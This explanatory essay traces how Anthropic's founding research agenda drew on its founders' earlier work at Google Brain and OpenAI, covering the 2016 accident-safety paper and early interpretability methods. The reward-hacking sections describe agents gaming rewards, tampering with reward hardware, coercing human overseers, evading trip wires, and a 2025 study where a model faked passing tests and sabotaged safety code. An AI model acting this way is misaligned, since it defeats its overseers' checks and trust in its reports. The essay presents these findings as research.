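# How much of Anthropic's founding research agenda came from Google Brain and how much from OpenAI

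## Anthropic's founding agenda and how its origins can be traced

People who had just left OpenAI, another AI laboratory, founded Anthropic, the American AI company best known for its Claude models, in January 2021. On May 28 of that year, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It said its research would aim to make large AI models more reliable, develop tools that make them more interpretable (easier for people to understand from the inside), and build human feedback more tightly into their development and use. It also cited seven pieces of its team's earlier research as credentials.

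Anthropic did not say where its team had done the earlier research behind its founding agenda. All of the founders came from OpenAI, but several had previously worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team. Working out how much of the agenda came from each place therefore requires tracing each item separately.

The items assume some knowledge of machine learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections a little at a time until the outputs improve. Because nobody sets these strengths by hand, people can build a network that works without knowing how it works.

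A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It can write whole passages by repeating that prediction. Its training text contains translations, computer code and much else, so it learns some skill at those too.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Somebody has to specify the reward, and if they specify it badly, the program can become very good at doing the wrong thing.

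In order of date, the seven pieces of research were:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from how people designed or trained a system
- learning from human preferences (2017), a way to train a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward
- AI and Compute (2018), a measurement of how fast the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing
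- scaling laws (2020), formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow
- circuit-based interpretability (2020), the study of small groups of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation
- GPT-3 (2020), a very large language model
- multimodal neurons (2021), single units that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words

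Three of these (AI and Compute, scaling laws and GPT-3) are about scaling up, which is not one of the three aims, although the first aim concerns models that are already large. They fit better with Anthropic's stated plan to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" on large-scale systems. The company said very little about its methods, and Tech Brew remarked at the time on how few details there were in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*. A press release is weak evidence of a research programme, so "founding agenda" here means the research Anthropic said in 2021 that it would do, together with the research in its 2021 and 2022 papers.

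### Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI from 2015 to 2020

Google Brain was a team within Google that worked on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. DeepMind was a London laboratory, best known for reinforcement learning, that Google bought in 2014. The two had separate staff, managers and research programmes until Google merged them into Google DeepMind in 2023.

The name "Google DeepMind" is ambiguous because writers used it for the London laboratory long before the merger. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, for instance, used it in that sense when comparing the laboratory with OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the interviewee and later Anthropic's chief executive, had worked at Google Brain, not at the London laboratory.

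OpenAI began at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. Amodei told Wiblin that it had about 55 people by July 2017. Its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei thought OpenAI's research agenda was very similar to DeepMind's because both laboratories concentrated on reinforcement learning across many environments and both had safety teams. He did not include Google Brain, which he had left a year earlier, in that comparison.

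However, people and projects did cross between the laboratories. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. Staff also moved from Google Brain to OpenAI. For example, Tang, Clark and Brockman welcomed Yaroslav Bulatov, who had trained large neural networks at Google Brain, in *Team update*, an OpenAI notice of new arrivals. Bulatov has no connection with Anthropic's founding.

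OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and in 2020 it released GPT-3 and then its first commercial product, which gave customers access to its models. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then vice president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues planned a project that would probably do less product development and more research.

### Where the founders had worked

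Accounts differ on how many founders Anthropic had. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, refers to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders", for a total of seven. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the other five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

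The possible eighth co-founder is Ben Mann, who helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI and has been part of Anthropic since January 2021. In a footnote to its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that people often call Mann a co-founder, but it leaves him out of the group. According to Dina, the company called him a co-founder twelve days before it filed, and a spokesperson said afterwards that this was still fair. But Dario Amodei had put the number at seven in 2024, and a company video that December featured seven. Seven is the better-supported count, so the table lists Mann last and doesn't count him among the co-founders.

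| Founder | Before OpenAI and Google Brain | Google Brain | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Baidu, November 2014 to October 2015 | Late 2015 to mid-2016 | July 2016 to December 2020 |
| Chris Olah | | By 2015, to about 2018 | About 2018 to 2020 |
| Tom Brown | Co-founder of Grouper, a start-up | About 2017 to 2018 | By 2017, then again from about 2018 to 2020 |
| Jack Clark | Journalist, last at Bloomberg, to 2016 | Never at Google | August 2016 to 2020 |
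| Daniela Amodei | Stripe, to about 2018 | Never at Google | About 2018 to 2020 |
| Sam McCandlish | Theoretical physicist | Never at Google | About 2018 to 2020 |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor | Never at Google | About 2019 to 2020 |
| *Ben Mann (not one of the seven)* | Software engineer at Google, among other jobs | No known role | By 2020, until he left with the founders |

All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, and three had also worked at Google Brain. Press accounts tend to mention only OpenAI. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), for example, has the summary line "Seven former OpenAI employees".

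Dario Amodei's dates are the most reliable because people recorded them at the time. OpenAI welcomed him from Google Brain in its staff notice for August 2016. That same month, the Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, introduced him in an interview as having recently moved. A year later, he told Wiblin that he had joined in July 2016.

Before joining Google, Dario Amodei helped lead Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, at the Chinese internet company Baidu. At Google, according to Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*, he worked on natural language processing and safety. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he rounds his time up to a year at Google Brain and about five years at OpenAI, but the dates give roughly nine months and four and a half years. The error is harmless, but the founders' recollections are typically about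 this imprecise.

Olah was at Google Brain before Amodei. In Anthropic's December 2024 video *Building Anthropic*, Olah recalls that Amodei joined and that they sat next to each other for a while. Olah also worked with Brown there and later moved to OpenAI. NeuronFeed's short directory entry *Chris Olah* says he led interpretability research at OpenAI. The date he left Google Brain is approximate.

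Brown took an unusual path, apparently from OpenAI to Google Brain and back. He co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, which came from OpenAI and DeepMind. The Org's *Tom Brown*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, places him at Google Brain with Ian Goodfellow's group, which designed attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, and credits him with leading the engineering of GPT-3 at OpenAI. The profile gives no dates, so the order is partly inferred, but in the founders' video one of them remembers a colleague at OpenAI whose goal was "to get Tom to come back". If that order is right, Brown had already done safety research at OpenAI before he went to Google, so he cannot simply be counted as someone who brought Google Brain's ideas to OpenAI.

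The other four came to OpenAI from outside Google:

- Clark had covered AI as a journalist, and became OpenAI's director of strategy and communications.
- Daniela Amodei had spent about five and a half years at Stripe, a payments company, after earlier work in international development. At OpenAI she managed people and ran some of the technical teams.
- Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* dates his arrival at OpenAI to 2019.
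- McCandlish had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford and a fellowship at Boston University, according to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*. NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish* puts him at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020.

NeuronFeed is a weak source, and the years it gives for the two physicists could easily be off by a year. Counting Mann as a founder would change little. The Org's *Benjamin Mann* lists him as a senior software engineer at Google but doesn't mention Google Brain, so the number of founders known to have worked at Google Brain would still be three.

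### What "originated" can mean

Someone who says that an idea originated at Google Brain may mean that the people who published it worked there at the time, that people there first got it to work, or that one of Anthropic's founders worked on it there. These can all be true of the same idea, but often only some of them are.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows that even publication can be an unclear guide to where ideas came from. When the paper came out, the Future of Life Institute credited it to researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and academia, and noted that Google and OpenAI had both presented it on their blogs. By August 2016 the institute was describing it as a paper Amodei had published at Google Brain before he left. Both descriptions are accurate. In the founders' video, one of them also recalls that the problems in the paper "often already existed in literature", so the paper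 may have made these ideas respectable without being the first to state them.

Whoever first described learning from human preferences did not necessarily build the version that Anthropic used. Amodei told Midha that, at OpenAI, he was one of the co-inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system against a reward model learned from people's comparisons of outputs. The 2017 paper also had authors from DeepMind, and anyone who counts DeepMind as "Google" may credit Google Brain with DeepMind's work. Anthropic applied the technique to language models.

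Olah worked on interpretability at Google Brain, then at OpenAI, then at Anthropic. This may be seen as a single research programme if credit goes to the individual researcher, though crediting employers would divide it among the three organisations.

Three questions keep these meanings apart:

1. Where did the first statement of the idea appear, and who employed its authors at the time?
2. Where did people build the working method, that is, the version that Anthropic took over and used?
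3. Which of Anthropic's founders had done the work, and where were they when they did it?

The first is the easiest to check, since papers carry dates and usually their authors' affiliations, though an affiliation can mislead if the author changed jobs near publication. The second requires comparing the techniques: what data people collected, what they trained, and which earlier work they built on. For the third, author lists show who took part, but not who had the idea or did most of the work. The main evidence for that is the founders' own account, much of which they gave years later in a video that their company produced. Where a founder's memory conflicts with a dated document, the document should take precedence.

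Parts of the agenda may have come from neither Google Brain nor OpenAI, but from DeepMind, universities or elsewhere. Christiano was writing about AI safety on his own blog as well as at OpenAI. Midha counted four of the first seven founders as having backgrounds in physics, where researchers often look for simple quantitative laws. Mann, according to The Org, had been an engineer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. None of this proves that a particular idea came from outside Google Brain and OpenAI, but a count limited to those two would miss any that did.

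Anthropic's list also doesn't cover everything the founders brought with them. It leaves out adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network get them wrong, even though Brown had worked on such attacks at Google Brain and Anthropic said it hoped to build "robust" systems. The founders might have moved on from that research, or might just as easily not have thought to mention it in a funding announcement.

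## The 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning

The oldest item on Anthropic's list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and four colleagues released on June 21, 2016. The paper reviews about 170 earlier works and reports no experiments of its own. It sorts the ways a machine learning system can do unintended harm into five problems and suggests simple tests that other researchers could use to start on each.

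"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. This excludes deliberate misuse. The paper classes a criminal fooling a face recognition system as a security problem, and a criminal training a program to break into websites as abuse. It mentions these topics briefly, along with privacy and fairness, and leaves them to others.

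The definition also doesn't depend on how powerful the system is. Much of the public discussion in 2016 was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. The authors thought this led to speculation without much precision, and they preferred faults that researchers could study in existing systems. They expected these faults to matter more as more systems learned by trial and error, worked in complicated surroundings and acted without a person approving each step.

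### Three places where things go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by where in the process the mistake occurred. Most of its categories concern the objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing. Training pushes the system towards higher scores.

- The designer wrote down the wrong objective. Unlimited data and perfect learning would not help, because the system would only get better at the wrong thing.
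- The designer knows the right objective, or could recognise good behaviour by looking at it, but looking is too expensive to do often. The system has to guess in between.
- The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong. The data may be too scarce or badly chosen, the model may be too simple, or the system may do damage while it is still learning.

Negative side effects and reward hacking belong to the first category, scalable oversight to the second, and safe exploration and distributional shift to the third. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains all five using the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office.

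### Side effects, and why a penalty on change fails

Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The objective doesn't mention the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves even a little time. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the walls, the electrical sockets and everything else in the office would need penalties too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore looks for a general penalty that would carry over from one task to another. It suggests that one may be possible because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good.

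The obvious candidate is a penalty on change itself. Call the state of the office at the start s₀ and its state at some later step sᵢ, and let d(sᵢ, s₀) measure how far apart the two are. The robot's score is then

task reward − λ · d(sᵢ, s₀)

where λ sets how heavily change counts. This fails because d ignores who caused the change. If somebody walks in and puts a coffee cup on a desk, the distance goes up and the robot loses points. It can win them back by removing the cup, or avoid the loss by keeping people out of the room. The designer wanted an unobtrusive robot and would get one that tries to hold the whole office still.

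A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The coffee cup then appears in both cases, so the robot isn't penalized for it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may well drop it. Measuring the distance between the two cases is also difficult, because a spinning fan can count as either constant or always changing, depending on how a programmer describes the room.

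Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing influence, meaning the robot's power to change things whether or not it uses that power. One existing measure, empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its future state. Roughly, it measures how many bits of information about the agent's choices could show up in the world. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes scores only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An onlooker who writes down everything the agent does raises the score to its maximum, although nothing important has changed. The robot could even lower its score by smashing the vase now, because it could no longer smash it later.

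"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered all of these as starting points. The first test it suggested was a toy world in which an agent moves a block past many vases, with a new layout each time so that the agent can't memorise where they are.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task, whereas a robot that breaks a vase while cleaning is still doing its job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot might pour it down the drain. Economists call this last failure Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target.

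The paper gives six causes of reward hacking. Some involve measurement, as when a robot can judge how clean an office is only through imperfect sensors. Another is complexity, because a more complicated agent has more chances to find a bug in its reward. A further cause, which seemed especially hard to remove, is that the reward has to be computed on physical hardware, such as a sensor or a chip, and a capable enough agent could tamper with that hardware. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

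Some of these problems had already occurred. An evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a time-keeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. Amodei found a clearer case after he moved to OpenAI, and described it to Wiblin in 2017. In a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, the program could score highest by circling through a small lagoon full of targets without ever finishing the race.

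Most of the ten defences in the paper cover only part of the problem. Capping the reward rules out rare, enormous payoffs but won't stop the robot from switching off its camera. Trip wires are weaknesses that designers plant and monitor to detect when an agent starts to cheat, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them and cheat somewhere else.

### Scalable oversight

The cleaning robot should throw out candy wrappers and put mobile phones aside. It could get this right by asking everybody in the office about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that did, as Amodei pointed out in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute. The designer's real goal might be for the user to be happy after inspecting the office for a few hours. Training needs far more examples than anyone could inspect that thoroughly, so designers use signals that are easier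 to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as its main approach to training agents with limited feedback. The agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. It therefore has to learn which readily available signals predict the real reward, and under what conditions. One way to do this is to train a separate model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. As a first test, the paper suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple balancing task, to see whether the agent would learn nearly as fast as it does when it sees every reward.

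Training a model to predict the reward is also the central step of the 2017 experiment on human preferences, which Amodei and Christiano helped run. Of the five problems, this one is most directly linked to a method that Anthropic later used.

### Safe exploration and distributional shift

A system that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous. The cleaning robot can safely experiment with mopping techniques, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers usually handled such dangers by hand, for instance by programming a robot helicopter to override its learned behaviour and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works if the designers can list the dangers in advance, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers unlikely for something like a power grid. The paper's suggestions include practising in simulation, starting from human demonstrations,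 and exploring only where the system can recover from a mistake. The paper describes safe exploration as arguably already the most studied of the five problems.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot trained on factory floors, which might damage an office with harsh cleaning products, or wash a pet with soap if it had never encountered one. The paper's main concern about distributional shift is that learning systems often make such mistakes with high confidence. The goal is a system that often performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly.

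Let x be an input and y the correct answer, with p₀ the distribution of the training data and p\* the distribution in use. When the two distributions differ, a standard remedy assumes that only the inputs shift, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). Engineers can then multiply the weight of each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. If the distributions are far apart, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. There is also little or no labelled data from the new setting, so nobody can check the assumption. If it is false, the system may still fail without warning.

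### Who wrote the paper

Amodei and Olah, who share the lead authorship, were at Google Brain, and so was Dan Mané. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. (The transcript of Amodei's interview with Conn puts Christiano at Stanford and Steinhardt at OpenAI, apparently because of misplaced commas. The paper itself is the better guide.)

People at the time treated it as Google's paper. OpenAI's own announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), describes the work as "led by Google Brain researchers", which deserves some weight because OpenAI could easily have claimed more credit. Krakovna (2016) called the paper a milestone and credited it to Google Brain in her title, *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. Olah claimed less for Google, presenting the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) as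 a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

OpenAI contributed somewhat more than its one author in six. According to the acknowledgements, Christiano did a minority of his work as a contractor, including some at OpenAI. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* names him and Greg Brockman as the OpenAI researchers behind the laboratory's post. Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, all of OpenAI, also gave the authors comments or discussed the ideas with them, as did Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor. At least three of Anthropic's seven founders therefore had some connection with the paper.

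Amodei left for OpenAI within weeks of publication. By the middle of 2017, half of the paper's authors (Amodei, Christiano and Schulman) worked there, but only Schulman had listed OpenAI as his affiliation in the paper.

### Where the ideas came from

The lead authors worked at Google Brain, which, according to the acknowledgements, provided a supportive environment and encouraged them to publish. Much of the content came from elsewhere.

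"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says in a footnote that its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of its authors, which had appeared on Christiano's blog, AI Control. So the idea in the paper most clearly linked to Anthropic's later methods came mainly from an author who wasn't at Google.

The paper also credits Steinhardt's 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Steinhardt wrote it as a doctoral student, hoping other AI researchers would also set out their views of the risks. It discusses ordinary and extraordinary engineering separately and has a section on near-term research with long-term goals. The 2016 paper took much the same approach, using faults in existing systems to study problems that might matter more later.

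Older ideas came from two organisations that worked on very advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had written about "reduced impact" in 2012, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites him on side effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied agents that tamper with their own rewards. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares gives MIRI's version of the wrong-objective problem: a superintelligent machine would do what its program specified, which might not match what people intended. A cleaning robot that switches off its camera has the same basic fault.

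But the two groups wanted different kinds of answers. In a MIRI agenda from the same year, Taylor and colleagues (2016) sought strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also rejected any solution that would stop working once the system discovered a particular fact. Amodei and colleagues looked for problems "ready for experimentation today", and remarked that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning.

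Amodei also brought some experience from Baidu. He told Wiblin that a speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be perfect for Americans and terrible for people with British or Indian accents. The paper mentions similar failures that some of its authors had seen first-hand, and proposes a speech system that detects when it is uncertain as a test project. Amodei also talked about Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Distributional shift was a familiar problem in statistics, but Amodei's interest in it seems to have started before he joined either laboratory.

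Several of the authors belonged to the same social and philanthropic circle, even though they had different employers. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that four of the six were friends and technical advisers of the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker he ran. When it gave OpenAI $30 million the following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

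These ties make the early praise less independent than it looks. Karnofsky and Krakovna had both discussed the work with its authors beforehand. The Future of Life Institute, which published Krakovna's article, had also supported Christiano's work with a grant. The ties also make it harder to credit a shared outlook to one employer, because these people would have been talking to each other wherever they worked.

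### Transparency was not one of the five

One of Anthropic's three aims in 2021 was to make AI models more interpretable. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) calls this transparency and covers it in a single line, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness and policy. The line describes the problem as how people can understand what complicated machine learning systems are doing, and cites four works, two of which Olah wrote or co-wrote.

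One of the lead authors already worked on interpretability, but the paper left it out of its main list of five problems. Perhaps the authors didn't consider it a kind of accident, although understanding a network may help someone notice any of the five. By July 2017 Amodei was naming transparency as an area that needed more work, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of his views. One of the paper's authors may be the source of Anthropic's interest in interpretability, but the paper itself can't be.

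### The founders' later view

In Anthropic's 2024 video, Amodei jokes that the paper began as a way to procrastinate from another project he has since forgotten. He and Olah decided to write down some open problems and connect them to the machine learning in use at the time. A founder who had also been at Google Brain remembers the paper as "almost a kind of political project". The idea was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable and find credible authors at several institutions. This founder spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

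The same founder thinks the list of five problems has not aged well: "I think it's not really the right problems". In this account, the paper mattered more as a "consensus-building exercise" that persuaded people to take safety seriously.

The political account fits the record, though it relies on memories of motives from eight years earlier. The paper's authors came from four institutions, and Olah's announcement emphasised work across institutions. The account is also compatible with what Amodei said closer to the time. He told Conn in 2016 that he wanted to bring together existing research that was scattered across largely unrelated fields. In 2017 he told Wiblin that many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines turning on their creators. A list of ordinary engineering faults was a sensible response to that belief, whether or not it included the right ones.

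### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish its white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Both companies were using cars on public roads to gather data and improve their software. Yet US investigators put much of the blame on people and organisations. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did so. The Tesla driver relied too heavily on the automation, and the car's method of keeping him engaged was ineffective.

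Raji and Dobbe give the Netflix Prize as an example of a side effect. The contest, which aimed to improve the company's film recommendations, led to a lawsuit over subscribers' private viewing records. Netflix stood to benefit while its subscribers bore the risk, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have compromised without legal pressure.

For scalable oversight, they used IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer, based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Those four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

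Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research should look at engineering practice, start from real cases, and give a say to the people a system affects. In their view, failures usually come from a network of people and organisations and rarely from a technical malfunction alone.

Some of this criticism is easy to answer. If Netflix knowingly traded its subscribers' privacy for better recommendations, that was not an accident as the 2016 paper defines one, and the paper names privacy as a separate urgent topic. The Watson case fits scalable oversight fairly well, because the designers couldn't get the information they needed and used an inadequate substitute. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a system may act too fast for a human supervisor to judge, which is close to what happened in the Tesla. Four cases, picked to match three headings, are too few to show how often failures are mainly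 organisational.

The Uber case is harder to dismiss because Uber already had a way to supervise its drivers, and its managers neglected it. The paper is almost entirely about what designers and algorithms should do, so a laboratory could make progress on all five problems and still have managers who ignore its safety measures.

### Which problems lasted

Other researchers soon drew on the paper in broader agendas. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists it among earlier taxonomies, alongside work by Soares, Taylor and Christiano. DeepMind planned to learn the reward function from the user's feedback and then train an agent on it. Under that plan, a badly written objective and one that is hard to evaluate are largely the same problem, since either way the designer no longer has to write the objective by hand.

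Schulman and Steinhardt later worked with Hendrycks and Carlini on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which set out a new list of four problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering machine learning systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Distributional shift fits fairly naturally under the first two. Side effects and safe exploration no longer have their own headings, although the new categories are broad enough to include parts of both.

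Those two problems also seem to have received less attention at Anthropic over time, at least under their original names. One likely reason is that they suit robots better than language models. A language model learns most of what it knows from existing text, so it can't break physical objects while learning.

Scalable oversight remained a research topic, but its meaning shifted. In the 2016 paper, the typical supervisor could recognise good work but lacked the time to keep checking it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic were more concerned with systems that might be better at a task than the people supervising them. They proposed experiments on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. In a first trial, participants took a broad multiple-choice exam and a timed reading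 test, and could chat with an unreliable language model before answering. They did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than they did without it.

Reward hacking became more important as companies used reinforcement learning to train language models on programming tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in prompts or in documents written for the purpose, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew to be vulnerable. One of the cheats, much like the robot switching off its camera, makes a program quit early with the signal for success, so that it appears to pass its tests.

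The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that an agent would tend to keep using a hack once it found one, but they did not predict that the bad behaviour would spread to other tasks, as it did here. When the researchers asked the model to work on code from their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

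## Interpretability at Google Brain and OpenAI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions interpretability in only one line, but Olah had already been working on it at Google for at least a year. He continued the work at OpenAI from about 2018 and at Anthropic from 2021. Two items on Anthropic's list come from his research at OpenAI: the 2020 circuits articles and the 2021 multimodal neurons paper. The list leaves out the interpretability articles he co-wrote at Google, but both items relied on tools that he and his colleagues had built there.

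### DeepDream

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, June 2015) showed the results of running an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, in reverse. The researchers started with an image of random noise and gradually changed it to move the classifier's output towards a label such as "banana". This worked poorly until they also required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in photographs.

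The team wanted to check what a network had learned. Engineers train a classifier on examples and hope it picks up the features that matter, such as a fork's handle and tines, and ignores the rest. When the team used the network to generate images of dumbbells, the images included muscular arms. Perhaps the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it.

In a variation, they began with a photograph, picked a layer of the network, and strengthened whatever that layer was already responding to. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike, which made the response stronger, and after many rounds a detailed bird appeared. Google released the code as DeepDream. It "grew into a small art movement", according to a Google blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018).

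DeepDream's three authors worked at Google, Olah as an intern. Their post doesn't name a team, so DeepDream may not strictly count as Google Brain work. The underlying idea came from the University of Montreal rather than Google or OpenAI. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, traces it to work that Erhan, Bengio and others published there in 2009.

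### How feature visualization works

Feature visualization means generating an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. For any given image, each unit produces a number, its activation. Let x be the image, θ the network's trained connection strengths, and aᵢ(θ, x) the activation of unit i. The goal is to find

x\* = arg max over x of aᵢ(θ, x)

which is the image that gives the highest activation. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts θ. Feature visualization holds θ fixed and adjusts the image:

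1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change in each pixel.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then return to step 2.

On their own, these steps produce an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the main ways of preventing this and introduced some new ones.

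One remedy is to shift, resize and rotate the image by small random amounts before each adjustment. If T stands for such a random change, the researchers are now maximising an average:

x\* = arg max over x of E_T[aᵢ(θ, T(x))]

A pattern that depends on each pixel's exact position stops working when the image moves slightly, but a picture of an ear still works. For most of their images, the three researchers made 2,560 adjustments, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, size changes of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

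They also represented the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusted the strength of each wave instead of adjusting pixels directly. They used a scaling that kept the fine waves from dominating. This produced better images sooner, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

Other groups had imposed a stronger constraint by using a second network, trained on real photographs, to keep the images realistic. Their results are the most lifelike, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the second one.

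A simpler approach would be to search a collection of photographs for the ones that most activate a unit, but photographs contain many things at once. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit might be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Everything in a generated image is there because it raised the activation.

Generated images can mislead too, because each shows only one extreme case. For one unit, the image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it most supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which made the researchers doubt that single units were always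 the right thing to study.

### The image model

Most of this work used one image classifier, GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as Google's entry in the 2014 ImageNet contest, where it won the classification task. It was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, which is why dogs appear so often in the research.

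The choice of model affects how far the results generalise. Olah and his colleagues said in 2018 that they used GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons they didn't understand. Studying the network that is easiest to interpret will probably make networks in general seem more interpretable than they are.

### From single units to decisions

Knowing what a unit responds to doesn't show whether it affects the network's answer. The article that the Google post announced, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), addressed this by combining feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output.

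Their estimate was simple. If h is a unit's activation and s is the network's score for a label, then

contribution ≈ h · ∂s/∂h

The second factor is how fast the score rises as the activation rises. In a photograph of a Labrador, for instance, a reader could find the units that respond to floppy ears and see where in the picture they were active and how much they raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

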